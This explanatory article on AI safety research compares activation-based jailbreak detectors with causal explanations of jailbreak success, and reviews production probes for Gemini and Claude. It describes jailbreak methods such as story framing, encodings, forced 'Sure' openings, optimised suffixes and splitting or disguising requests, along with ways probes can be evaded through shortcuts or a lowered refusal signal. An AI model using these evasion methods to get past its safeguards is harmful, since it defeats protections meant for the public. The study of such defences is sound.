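# Detecting jailbreaks from a model's activations versus explaining why they succeed

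## What is the difference between detecting a jailbreak and explaining it?

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model answer a harmful request that it would refuse if asked plainly. The writer might put the request inside a short story, spell it in Morse code, or tell the model to begin its reply with "Sure". The attack succeeds if the model gives the harmful answer, but a prompt that fails is still a jailbreak. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, defines a jailbreak by its purpose, as an attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs".

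Some researchers build detectors that flag a prompt when the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt, resemble those from earlier jailbreaks. Others look for the internal change that made a particular jailbreak work. Both groups use activations and often the same mathematics, so readers can easily mistake a detection result for an explanation.

### Where refusal comes from

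Models learn to refuse late in their training. Developers first train a model to predict the next word on a large body of internet text, which gives it most of its abilities, including some that developers don't want it to use. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of good replies. Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce replies that the second model scores highly. These later stages teach the language model to decline harmful requests but do not reliably remove its ability to answer them.

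*Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) proposes two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. For example, a prompt may ask for a reply that opens with cheerful agreement. The instruction looks harmless, but a refusal would fit awkwardly after that opening. The second reason is mismatched generalization. General training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to read a request in an encoding such as base64 even though its refusal training contained nothing similar.

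Both reasons concern training, and they help explain why jailbreaks exist in general. To find out what changed inside a model when it read a particular prompt, researchers have to look at its activations.

### What researchers read and what they change

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. A transformer, the design behind current chat models, cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector for each token position. Every layer reads this running vector and adds something to it. The running vector is called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

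$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here Attn is the attention module, which moves information between token positions, and MLP is a small network that transforms each position separately. The term $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its output. The formula omits a rescaling step. At any depth, the stream equals the original token's vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This makes it convenient both to read and to modify, since a vector that a researcher adds at one layer passes on to the layers after it.

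A direction is a vector in this space along which researchers think some property varies. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) computed candidate directions by running 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, averaging each group's activations at a given layer and token position, and taking the difference between the two averages. Projecting a new prompt's activations onto a direction gives a number that measures how far along the direction they lie. The harmfulness signal is the part of the activations that varies with whether the request is harmful, and the refusal signal is the part that varies with whether the model is about to refuse.

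Researchers in this area often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label such as "harmful" from a frozen model's activations. If the probe is accurate, the activations contain information about the label, but the model may not use it.

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs to see whether its behaviour changes. When Arditi and colleagues added their direction to a Gemma model's activations, the model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

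Activation patching replaces chosen activations in one run with those from another. If inserting activations from a refused prompt into a jailbroken run restores the refusal, the difference between the two sets of activations affected the outcome.

### Four claims about one prompt

Suppose a user asks for a chapter of a novel in which a character explains how to make a weapon, and a detector flags the prompt. The flag could support any of four claims:

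- this prompt is a jailbreak attempt;
- the request in it is harmful;
- the attack will succeed;
- this is why it succeeded.

Each claim needs its own data.

To show that a detector recognises jailbreak attempts, a researcher needs labelled attack prompts and ordinary prompts, but the model does not have to answer them. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) used 100 jailbreak and 100 benign prompts to evaluate a defence that bypasses suspicious layers during the run. With the defence on, 78 of the jailbreak prompts led to disrupted or harmless output, and the study counted these as true positives. That figure reflects the defence as well as the detector, and the defence deserves credit only for prompts that would have worked without it.

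A request's harmfulness depends on its goal, however it is framed. The labels must therefore describe the goal, and the data should include harmful and harmless goals in the same framing. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) includes prompts built for this purpose. One places a benign goal, advice on how to avoid drunk driving, in an elaborate request from a novelist who wants a realistic chapter about colleagues planning their way home from a bar. Without such examples, a detector could get a perfect score by recognising the novelist framing instead of the harmful goal.

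Whether an attack succeeds depends on the model as well as the prompt, so measuring success requires running the model and judging its answer. Arditi and colleagues judged each answer twice. They searched it for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", and they used a separate classifier to check whether the content was unsafe, because a reply can contain no refusal and still be incoherent or harmless. This has to be repeated for each model, as the counts in Kumar and Ahuja's *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) show. They started with 10,800 jailbreak prompts made with 35 methods and set aside a fifth, about 2,160, for testing. From these, they kept only the cases in which the model refused the original request but answered the jailbreak, which left 225 for a Llama model and 438 for a Gemma model. A detector of jailbreak attempts should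 flag all 2,160 prompts, but most of them give no successful attack to explain.

The claim about cause is the only one of the four that needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The other three describe how someone wrote the prompt, what it asked for, and how the model replied. To explain why the attack succeeded, a researcher also needs a run in which one thing is different. An explanation tested by such an intervention is a causal diagnosis. Kumar and Ahuja, for example, pair each successful jailbreak with the refused original and look for the smallest set of changes to the jailbreak's activations that restores the refusal.

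Researchers can also change activations to make a failed attack succeed. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) used 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks, matched by instruction. The successful attacks included a suffix found by optimisation. The researchers copied attention outputs from the successful run into the failed one, at the chat-template tokens that follow the prompt. In most cases, this made the failed attack succeed.

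Some researchers draw this distinction in their own work. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (2026) reports that the separation between refusal and compliance in the activations broke down more in one small model than in another, which matched the models' behavior. The paper calls this "directional evidence, not a causal test" and adds that a causal claim would require activation patching.

### A model with two numbers

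A toy model illustrates the difference between detecting a jailbreak and identifying its cause. The model's internal state consists of just two numbers, a harmfulness signal *a* and a refusal signal *b*. It refuses when *b* is above 1 and answers otherwise. One detector reads *a*, another reads *b*, and a third reads the sum *a + b*. Each fires when its reading is above 1.

| Prompt | State (*a*, *b*) | Detector on *a* | Detector on *b* | Detector on *a + b* | Model |
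|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (2, 2) | fires | fires | fires | refuses |
| Harmless request | (0, 0) | silent | silent | silent | answers |
| Successful jailbreak | (2, 0) | fires | silent | fires | answers |

All three detectors classify the first two prompts correctly. A thousand more prompts with the same two states would not help to choose between the detectors, because *a* and *b* rise and fall together in that data. The jailbreak is the first prompt that breaks this pattern. The detectors on *a* and on *a + b* catch it, and the detector on *b* misses it.

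We can test which variable controls refusal by changing each one in the jailbreak run. Copying *a* from the refused run changes nothing, since it is 2 in both runs. Raising *a* to 10 gives (10, 0), and the model still answers. Copying *b* from the refused run gives (2, 2), and the model refuses. So *b* determines the outcome, even though the detector on *b* missed the attack. The detector on *a* never made a mistake, which shows that the best detector can read a variable that has no effect on the outcome.

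Which detector is better also depends on what it is meant to detect. *a* is better for detecting that a request is harmful, and *b* is better for predicting that an attack will succeed, because the model will answer a harmful request when *b* is low. Neither number can be used to identify jailbreak attempts in general, because a harmless request in a novelist's framing could have the state (0, 0) like any other harmless request.

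Steering can mislead in this model too. The subtraction method, applied to the first two prompts, gives (2, 2) − (0, 0) = (2, 2), a direction that mixes both signals equally. Adding it to the jailbreak's state gives (4, 2), and the model refuses. Adding its two parts separately gives (4, 0), which the model answers, and (2, 2), which it refuses, so only the second part causes refusal. Someone who tested only the combined direction could wrongly conclude that the mixture controls refusal. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that an intervention may act on several features at once, so successful steering is evidence of causal influence but does not explain the mechanism.

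A single *b* is a simplification of real models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 sets of refusals and found that they differ by category. Restoring *b* also doesn't show what in the prompt lowered it. However, a pattern like the one in the third row does occur in real models. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high.

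The gap between detecting and explaining also appears outside jailbreaks. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness and split the model's activations into 16,384 component features. They ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings. That is far more overlap than chance would produce, but most of the features that aligned best with the probe were not among those that mattered most to the answer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compared two models that process images and text. Probes were informative in both, but changing the activations along a single direction had a clear effect in one and no reliable effect in the other.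 The same paper notes that probing many layers takes little compute and intervening on them takes a lot, which makes it tempting to stop at the probe.

### Blocking, repairing and predicting

An operator can often decide whether to block a prompt without knowing why a jailbreak works. Developers already combine refusal training with filters on inputs and outputs, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, an account of the International AI Safety Report. A filter has to be right often enough, with acceptable drawbacks. In the toy model, the detector on *a* would be enough, and it would block the prompt that the model otherwise answers. The operator does need to know whether the filter detects attempts or harm, because a filter for attempts may also block the novelist with the drunk-driving chapter.

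Repairing a model requires more. An engineer guided by the detector on *a* might train the model to produce a stronger harmfulness signal, but that would only move the jailbreak's state from (2, 0) to (3, 0), and the model would still answer. The repair has to keep *b* high whenever *a* is high. Even a correct diagnosis may not be enough for that. Barez and colleagues point out that a validated mechanism does not automatically give reliable control over behaviour, and that an intervention that works in one model or setting may fail in another.

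Predicting the next attack is harder still, because a detector's results cover only the attacks it was tested on. Knowing why past attacks succeeded can suggest where to look for new ones. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) started from mismatched generalization and hypothesised that techniques a model resists one at a time would succeed when combined, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training. In the toy model, someone who knows that *b* decides the outcome can search for other prompts that lower *b*, whatever their wording. Some of those prompts might also lower *a*. Their state would be (0, 0), the model would answer, and all three detectors would miss them, including the two that had caught every harmful prompt until then.

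## How do activation detectors work, and how well do they do in use?

The toy model's state has two numbers, and anyone can see which one controls refusal. A real residual stream has thousands of numbers at every token position, with nothing to indicate what each one represents. Developers therefore build a detector, called a probe, by using labelled text to fit a weight for each number.

### Building a probe

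The meaning of a detector's flag depends on the labels in its training data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on about 3,200 prompts to recognize when users of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ask for help with a cyberattack. Roughly three fifths of the prompts were attack requests, such as how to carry out a SQL injection (a way of breaking into a database), and the rest were harmless. A flag therefore means that a request looks harmful, but doesn't show whether Gemini would answer it.

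The developers then run each text through the frozen model and save the activations from chosen layers and token positions. Call the saved vector $h$. A linear probe multiplies each entry of $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ is the vector of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe means finding the $w$ and $b$ that make the total loss small. The loss is $-\log p$ for a harmful example and $-\log(1-p)$ for a harmless one, so a confident mistake adds much more to the loss than a hesitant one. Statisticians call this method logistic regression.

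Finally, the developers choose a threshold, the value of $p$ above which the detector fires. In the toy model, the detector on *a + b* corresponds to $w = (1, 1)$ and $b = -1$. It gives the plain harmful request a probability of 0.95, the successful jailbreak 0.73 and the harmless request 0.27. The detector therefore catches the jailbreak at a threshold of 0.5 but misses it at 0.8.

Developers usually set the threshold by deciding how many false alarms they can accept. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Anthropic's Claude models in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and set the threshold so that a detector flagged 0.1% of the real chatbot conversations in WildChat. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack.

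Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations the model already computes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

### Which activations to read

A model computes one vector for each token in a prompt at each layer. The last token is a natural place to read the prompt because chat models process text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole prompt. A detector that runs while the model is writing needs a score at every token, and developers then have to combine these scores into one decision.

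Averaging a probe's token scores works badly on long inputs. Suppose a harmful request takes up 50 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt. If the probe scores the harmful tokens at +10 and all the others at −1, the average is −0.999 and the prompt isn't flagged. Using the highest score instead gives +10, which triggers a flag. But then a single spuriously high score is enough to flag a harmless prompt, and longer prompts are more likely to contain one. If one harmless token in a million gets such a score, and these errors are independent, a harmless 900,000-token prompt has about a 60% chance of causing a false alarm.

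Kramár and colleagues compared designs that handle this trade-off differently:

- The linear probe averages its scores over all tokens.
- An attention probe also takes an average, but learns to give some tokens more weight than others.
- MultiMax takes the highest-scoring token for each of several learned scoring rules and adds up the results.
- The max-of-rolling-means probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then uses the highest window.

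All the designs except the linear probe first pass the activations through a small neural network. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data.

The researchers trained the detectors on short prompts and deliberately tested them on different kinds of data. The long test prompts combined a request with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Another test set contained attack requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. For comparison, the researchers also asked Gemini models to judge the prompts directly.

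| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Story attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Max-of-rolling-means probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
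| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The linear probe missed almost every long attack. MultiMax caught nearly all of them but also flagged about one in thirteen long harmless prompts. The max-of-rolling-means probe avoided both problems without being trained on long prompts. Adding long prompts to the training data also fixed the attention probe, but made training 22 times as expensive.

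The max-of-rolling-means probe, which the researchers selected for further tests, did worse on stories, missing 42% of them, about twice as many as Flash. It also missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation, compared with 14% for Flash. Oddly, it missed 8.6% of plain short attacks but only 2.4% when the researchers wrapped the same requests in publicly known jailbreaks. This may be partly because the extra text gives the probe more windows from which to take its maximum.

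Flash has the lowest weighted error in Kramár and colleagues' main results, which don't support their claim that one of their probes outperforms all the language models. The ranking changes if missed attacks count only a fifth as much. The selected design then has an error of 0.88%, against 1.32% for Flash, but at its new threshold it misses 70% of the stories. So whether the probe or Flash is better depends on how much a missed attack matters compared with a false alarm. The probe is clearly cheaper to run, by a factor of more than 10,000.

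The two teams also chose different layers. Kramár and colleagues used activations from one layer halfway through the model, which let them store the activations on disk and try new designs quickly. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from every layer into one long vector and found that using fewer layers always gave worse results. That much data is slow to store and reload, so they recomputed the activations during training.

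The benefit of a non-linear probe is harder to judge. The linear probe did poorly in the Gemini tests, but Kramár and colleagues had tuned their training setup for larger probes. On a set of public classification tasks, their linear probe had a median score of 0.81, while logistic regression from earlier research reached 0.94. (The score is the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one.) Some of the linear probe's poor results on Gemini may therefore come from its training. Cunningham and colleagues got good results from a linear probe after changing its training.

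### Reading the answer as the model writes it

The Gemini probes process only the user's input, which can look harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered pieces of a question through the functions of a codebase and told the model to assemble and answer it. Other attackers told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which got past a classifier that processed only the answer. To catch both kinds of attack, the researchers built detectors that score the answer token by token in the context of the prompt and can stop the answer midway.

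This makes training harder, because each label describes a whole exchange but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless chemistry question, and one later turns to nerve agents. Ordinary logistic fitting pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared opening, since half of the exchanges that begin this way are harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the fitting. They averaged the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that one stray high score would not raise an alarm. They also gave each position $t$ its own weight in the loss:

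$$\lambda_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at position $t$, and $\tau$, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on high scores. A position with a score of 3 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −5. Rating the chemistry question as harmless therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confident alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot. Removing either change made the probe worse, and removing both made it worse still.

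The probe read Claude Sonnet 4's activations. It was trained on synthetic exchanges based on a written "constitution" of rules about what the model may and may not say about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The researchers tested the detector on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had tried to get information about such weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the training data. An attack counted as successful if the answer was harmful and the detector never fired.

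The researchers compared the probe with two classifier models that read the text, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 and a model about a third of that size. With every detector set to flag 0.1% of the everyday chats in WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks got past the probe. It did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the Haiku one. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so it would be less convenient for scientists even though all the detectors had the same false-alarm rate on everyday chats.

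Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone, and better than combining the two text classifiers. The researchers chose the best weights for the average using the test data, which can make results look better than they are, but equal weights did almost as well.

Cunningham and colleagues attribute the improvement to limited overlap between the detectors' mistakes. If two detectors each miss 5% of attacks independently, only 0.25% of attacks get past both. Adding a second detector doesn't help if it misses the same attacks as the first. The scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than those of the two text classifiers. This suggests that the probe picks up signals that the text classifiers don't, although the researchers did not identify them.

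### Rare attacks and staged detection

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are attacks, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. It flags 95 attacks and about 1,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 9% of the requests it flags are attacks. If every flag leads to a refusal, the operator refuses more than ten harmless requests for each attack it stops.

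Developers therefore place detectors in stages. A probe that takes little compute checks all traffic with a low threshold, and a classifier that takes more compute checks only what the probe flags. Suppose the probe catches 99 of the 100 attacks and flags 5% of the harmless requests, about 50,000. If the classifier then confirms 96 of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.2% of the harmless requests it checks, the system produces 96 correct flags and about 100 false ones. The classifier runs on only about 5% of the traffic.

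This works only if the classifier can clear the harmless requests that the probe wrongly flagged. Those requests look more suspicious than average, so 0.2% may be optimistic. If both detectors made the same mistakes, the second stage would remove hardly any false alarms, so the low correlation between the probe and the Haiku classifier helps here too.

Cunningham and colleagues built such a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The researchers compared it with three earlier designs. In the table, compute is relative to the oldest design, and a serious jailbreak is a single method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

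| System | Computing cost | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

In a month-long shadow deployment, a trial on live traffic in which flags normally don't affect users, the probe forwarded only about 5.5% of the traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's own summary of the research, estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to computation if it ran on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first published version of the classifiers.

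The evidence for better protection is weaker. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate for the design with two text classifiers, that many attempts would produce an average of 1.7 serious jailbreaks. Even if the final system were no better than that design, red-teamers would find one or none nearly half the time, assuming attempts were independent and equally skilled. The final system also refused slightly more real traffic than the two-classifier design did.

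Anthropic describes the 0.05% figure as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that were refused. Some of those refusals may therefore have been correct.

The Gemini team used stages differently, relying on the probe alone when its score was very low or very high and sending the cases in between to Flash. The best version had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. The team reports the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The error bars are wide and overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the reduction in error.

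### Probes in later systems

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the deployment of probes against cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini. For Anthropic's later models, the most specific descriptions of probes come from outside the company. NeuralTrust, a security company, describes a two-stage cyber safeguard for Claude Opus 5 in which a probe screens the activations of all traffic and passes flagged conversations to a language-model classifier. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes probes that monitor three categories of use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 lists "real-time classifier guards" among the protections against chemical and biological misuse, a term that could cover both probes and text classifiers.

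A flagged request can go to another model instead of being refused. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 detect cyber use, an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over, according to Anthropic's report on Fable 5. A false alarm then does less harm because the user still gets an answer.

Harmless work still sets off these safeguards. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's system card, thezvi notes that safety classifiers triggered on 5% of FrontierBench, a test of model capabilities, down from 42%. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 that its classifiers will continue to block some harmless or borderline uses because the company wants a wider safety margin for a model with stronger cyber abilities.

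### An alarm without a diagnosis

Activation detectors can be useful even if they don't explain why a jailbreak succeeds. Developers can justify using them by measuring how many attacks they catch, how often they interrupt harmless users and how much they cost to run.

Both January studies rely on measurements of this kind, and neither needs a causal claim. Even if the signal that the Claude probe detects had no effect on refusal, like *a* in the toy model, the probe would catch the same number of attacks and raise the same number of false alarms. The same defense applies to Latent Guard, a detector that Zhao and colleagues built on the harmfulness signal.

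Developers can improve a detector without understanding it. Kramár and colleagues tested about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. Late in the search, the best programs contained comments about obscure ideas such as "Holographic Attention". The final design had a weighted error of 2.53%, about the same as the probe the researchers had selected.

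A detector can also act before the model has finished its answer, whereas a causal diagnosis has to wait for an attack to succeed. The detector may even catch an attack that nobody has studied.

Unlike fires, attackers change their behaviour to avoid detection. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. In 2025, Anthropic found that a detector adding only one layer's worth of computation could slightly outperform a separate classifier that increased computation by about 25%, but it advised testing the detectors against adaptive red-teamers before trusting the results.

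Anthropic now argues that probes are harder to fool than text classifiers because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. Neither of its experiments tests this claim directly. The first used a fixed set of 7,000 exchanges, so attackers could not adapt to the probe, and in the second, red-teamers faced the probe and the classifier together. How hard a probe is to fool also depends on which features it responds to. If a feature merely happened to accompany harmful requests in the training data, an attacker may be able to write a harmful request without it.

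## What has a detector learned when it is almost always right?

A detector can be right about almost every prompt without giving any clue to why some attacks succeed. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts to jailbreak a model and 200 succeed. A detector flags 98% of the successful attempts (196) and 98% of the failed ones (784). The success rate is then 20% among the 980 flagged attempts and 20% among the 20 unflagged ones, the same as among all 1,000.

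An operator would find this detector useful because it misses only 4 of the 200 successful attacks. But a signal that is equally present in successful and failed attacks cannot explain the difference between them. In the toy model, for example, the harmfulness signal is equally high in the refused request and the successful jailbreak.

This doesn't prove the signal is irrelevant. An attack might need both the signal and something else that only successful attempts have. Counting flags can also hide a difference, because the successful attacks could all score just above the threshold and the failed ones far above it. Researchers therefore have to compare the two groups' scores as well as their flags.

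Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, using 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They put each request inside one of five kinds of jailbreak wrapper, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 27 of them. They then scored the same prompts with a classifier they had trained to recognise harmful requests. The classifier reads how much attention the model pays to a few extra tokens, which are inserted at a fixed place before the user's text so that every reading comes from the same position.

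At a threshold that flagged about 6% of harmless prompts, the classifier blocked 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones. Without blocking, the success rate was 11% among the attacks it blocked and 35% among those it did not block. Blocking reduced the number of harmful answers from 27 to 23, but most of the blocked attacks would have failed anyway.

With only 27 successes, the size of this gap is uncertain, and automated judges decided which answers counted as harmful. Several other internal readings gave the same reversed ranking on Llama. On a Mistral model, successful and failed attacks scored about the same, with a random successful attack scoring higher than a random failed one 47% of the time. Mistral already answered 68% of the requests without a wrapper, so the wrappers could change little.

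The classifier did its intended task reasonably well, ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one 80% of the time even when both were wrapped. Luo and colleagues also trained a second classifier on attack outcomes. It was good at ranking successful attacks above failed ones, so the model's internal state contained information about success.

### High accuracy on familiar data

A probe trained to detect harmful prompts may have learned a shortcut, a cue other than harmfulness itself that predicts the label in the training data. The prompts labeled harmful may also differ from the harmless ones in length, topic or phrasing, and the probe could rely on any of these differences.

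Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, looked for shortcuts in probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each training set combined harmful prompts from one public dataset with harmless prompts from another. Each probe was a support vector machine, which places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples of each, and it used the last layer's activations at the last token. The probes were more than 98% accurate for every model on held-out prompts from the same datasets.

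The researchers then tested the probes on datasets they had not used in training. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the percentage of prompts the probes classified correctly for three of the models.

| Model | Harmful training data | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
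|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |

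HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so the score of 0.0% means the Gemma probe labelled every HarmBench prompt harmless. No probe in the study detected half of the harmful prompts in a new dataset. Larger models did not help. On Llama-3.1-70B, the two probes detected 13.0% and 0.5% of HarmBench prompts.

Part of the problem could be the threshold. On new data, a probe may still score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones even though all the scores have dropped. Luo and colleagues found something like this when they tested their classifier on WildJailbreak, another collection of prompts. It still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones 85% of the time, but at the old threshold its F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, fell from 0.93 to 0.56.

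Changing the threshold would not have fully fixed the Gemma probe. It flagged about 10% of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the harmful HarmBench requests, so those Dolly prompts scored higher than every HarmBench request. A lower threshold might have caught many of the missed requests, but it would also have flagged even more Dolly prompts.

### What the follow-up tests rule out

Wang and colleagues first tested how much of the original accuracy requires a language model. They trained Naive Bayes classifiers, which count how often words and short phrases occur in each class, without using activations. On the same datasets, these classifiers scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. A probe's 98% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it detects meaning, because word counts alone nearly solve the task. This doesn't show that the probe relies on the same words, since two classifiers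 can reach similar accuracy in different ways.

For the next test, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of each request with innocent ones and keep the rest of the sentence, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harmfulness should label the new version harmless. The accuracy of the Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on Alpaca and AdvBench fell from 99.5% on the original requests to 20.6% on the rewritten ones, so it still flagged about four out of five harmless requests. Across all the models and datasets in this test, accuracy on the rewritten requests was between 8% and 37%.

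This shows that a request doesn't have to be harmful for the probe to flag it, but not yet which remaining cue triggers the flag. GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that resembled the original words, so the rewritten requests kept some of the old vocabulary and could sound strange, as the bread example does.

To test whether the sentence pattern caused the false alarms, the researchers had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless requests in different sentence structures while keeping their new meaning. The Llama probe's accuracy on the AdvBench requests recovered to 96.0%. The subject of the requests had stayed the same, so it did not cause the false alarms.

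This recovery could also have happened because the probes label most unfamiliar requests harmless, as the tests on new datasets suggest, and a paraphrase is less familiar. The probe could then be right about the paraphrased bread request for the same reason it was wrong about HarmBench. The test covered only paraphrases of the harmless versions. Paraphrasing the original harmful requests too would help settle this, because a probe that detects harmfulness should still flag them.

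Besides sentence patterns, the probes used alarming words as a shortcut. XSTest, a public test set, includes harmless prompts with such words, like "How to kill a Python process", and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether a different layer or classifier would fix the problem. Probes on the first layer already reached 94% to 98% on familiar data, although the model has done little processing by then. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all did badly on AdvBench when it was new to them. Replacing the support vector machine with logistic regression or a small neural network made little difference on the rewritten requests, where accuracy stayed between about 23% and 30%.

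The researchers' comparison with base models, which have not had the later training that teaches refusal, is more relevant to jailbreaks. Probes on three base models scored above 99% on familiar data, about the same as probes on the chat versions. On unseen data, the base-model probes did slightly better than the chat-model probes in two of the three comparisons. Refusal training, which a jailbreak has to overcome, can't explain high accuracy on a base model, so the same accuracy on a chat model is no evidence that the probe has found anything to do with refusal.

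### Are probes or training sets at fault?

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm". Their experiments support this only for probes trained on two classes that came from different datasets.

The models themselves can recognise these harmful requests. When the researchers asked three of them directly whether a prompt was malicious, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset, including HarmBench. This makes it less likely that the models are the limiting factor, but it doesn't prove that the probes could have found the same information, because asking the question may cause the model to work out whether the prompt is harmful.

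Some probes do work well on new data. In *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), a linear probe trained on JailbreakBench data missed only 2 of 400 HarmBench prompts. Good transfer is still ambiguous, because a shortcut that works in both datasets transfers too. According to the same paper, most JailbreakBench and AdvBench requests contain direct verbs such as "make" and "create".

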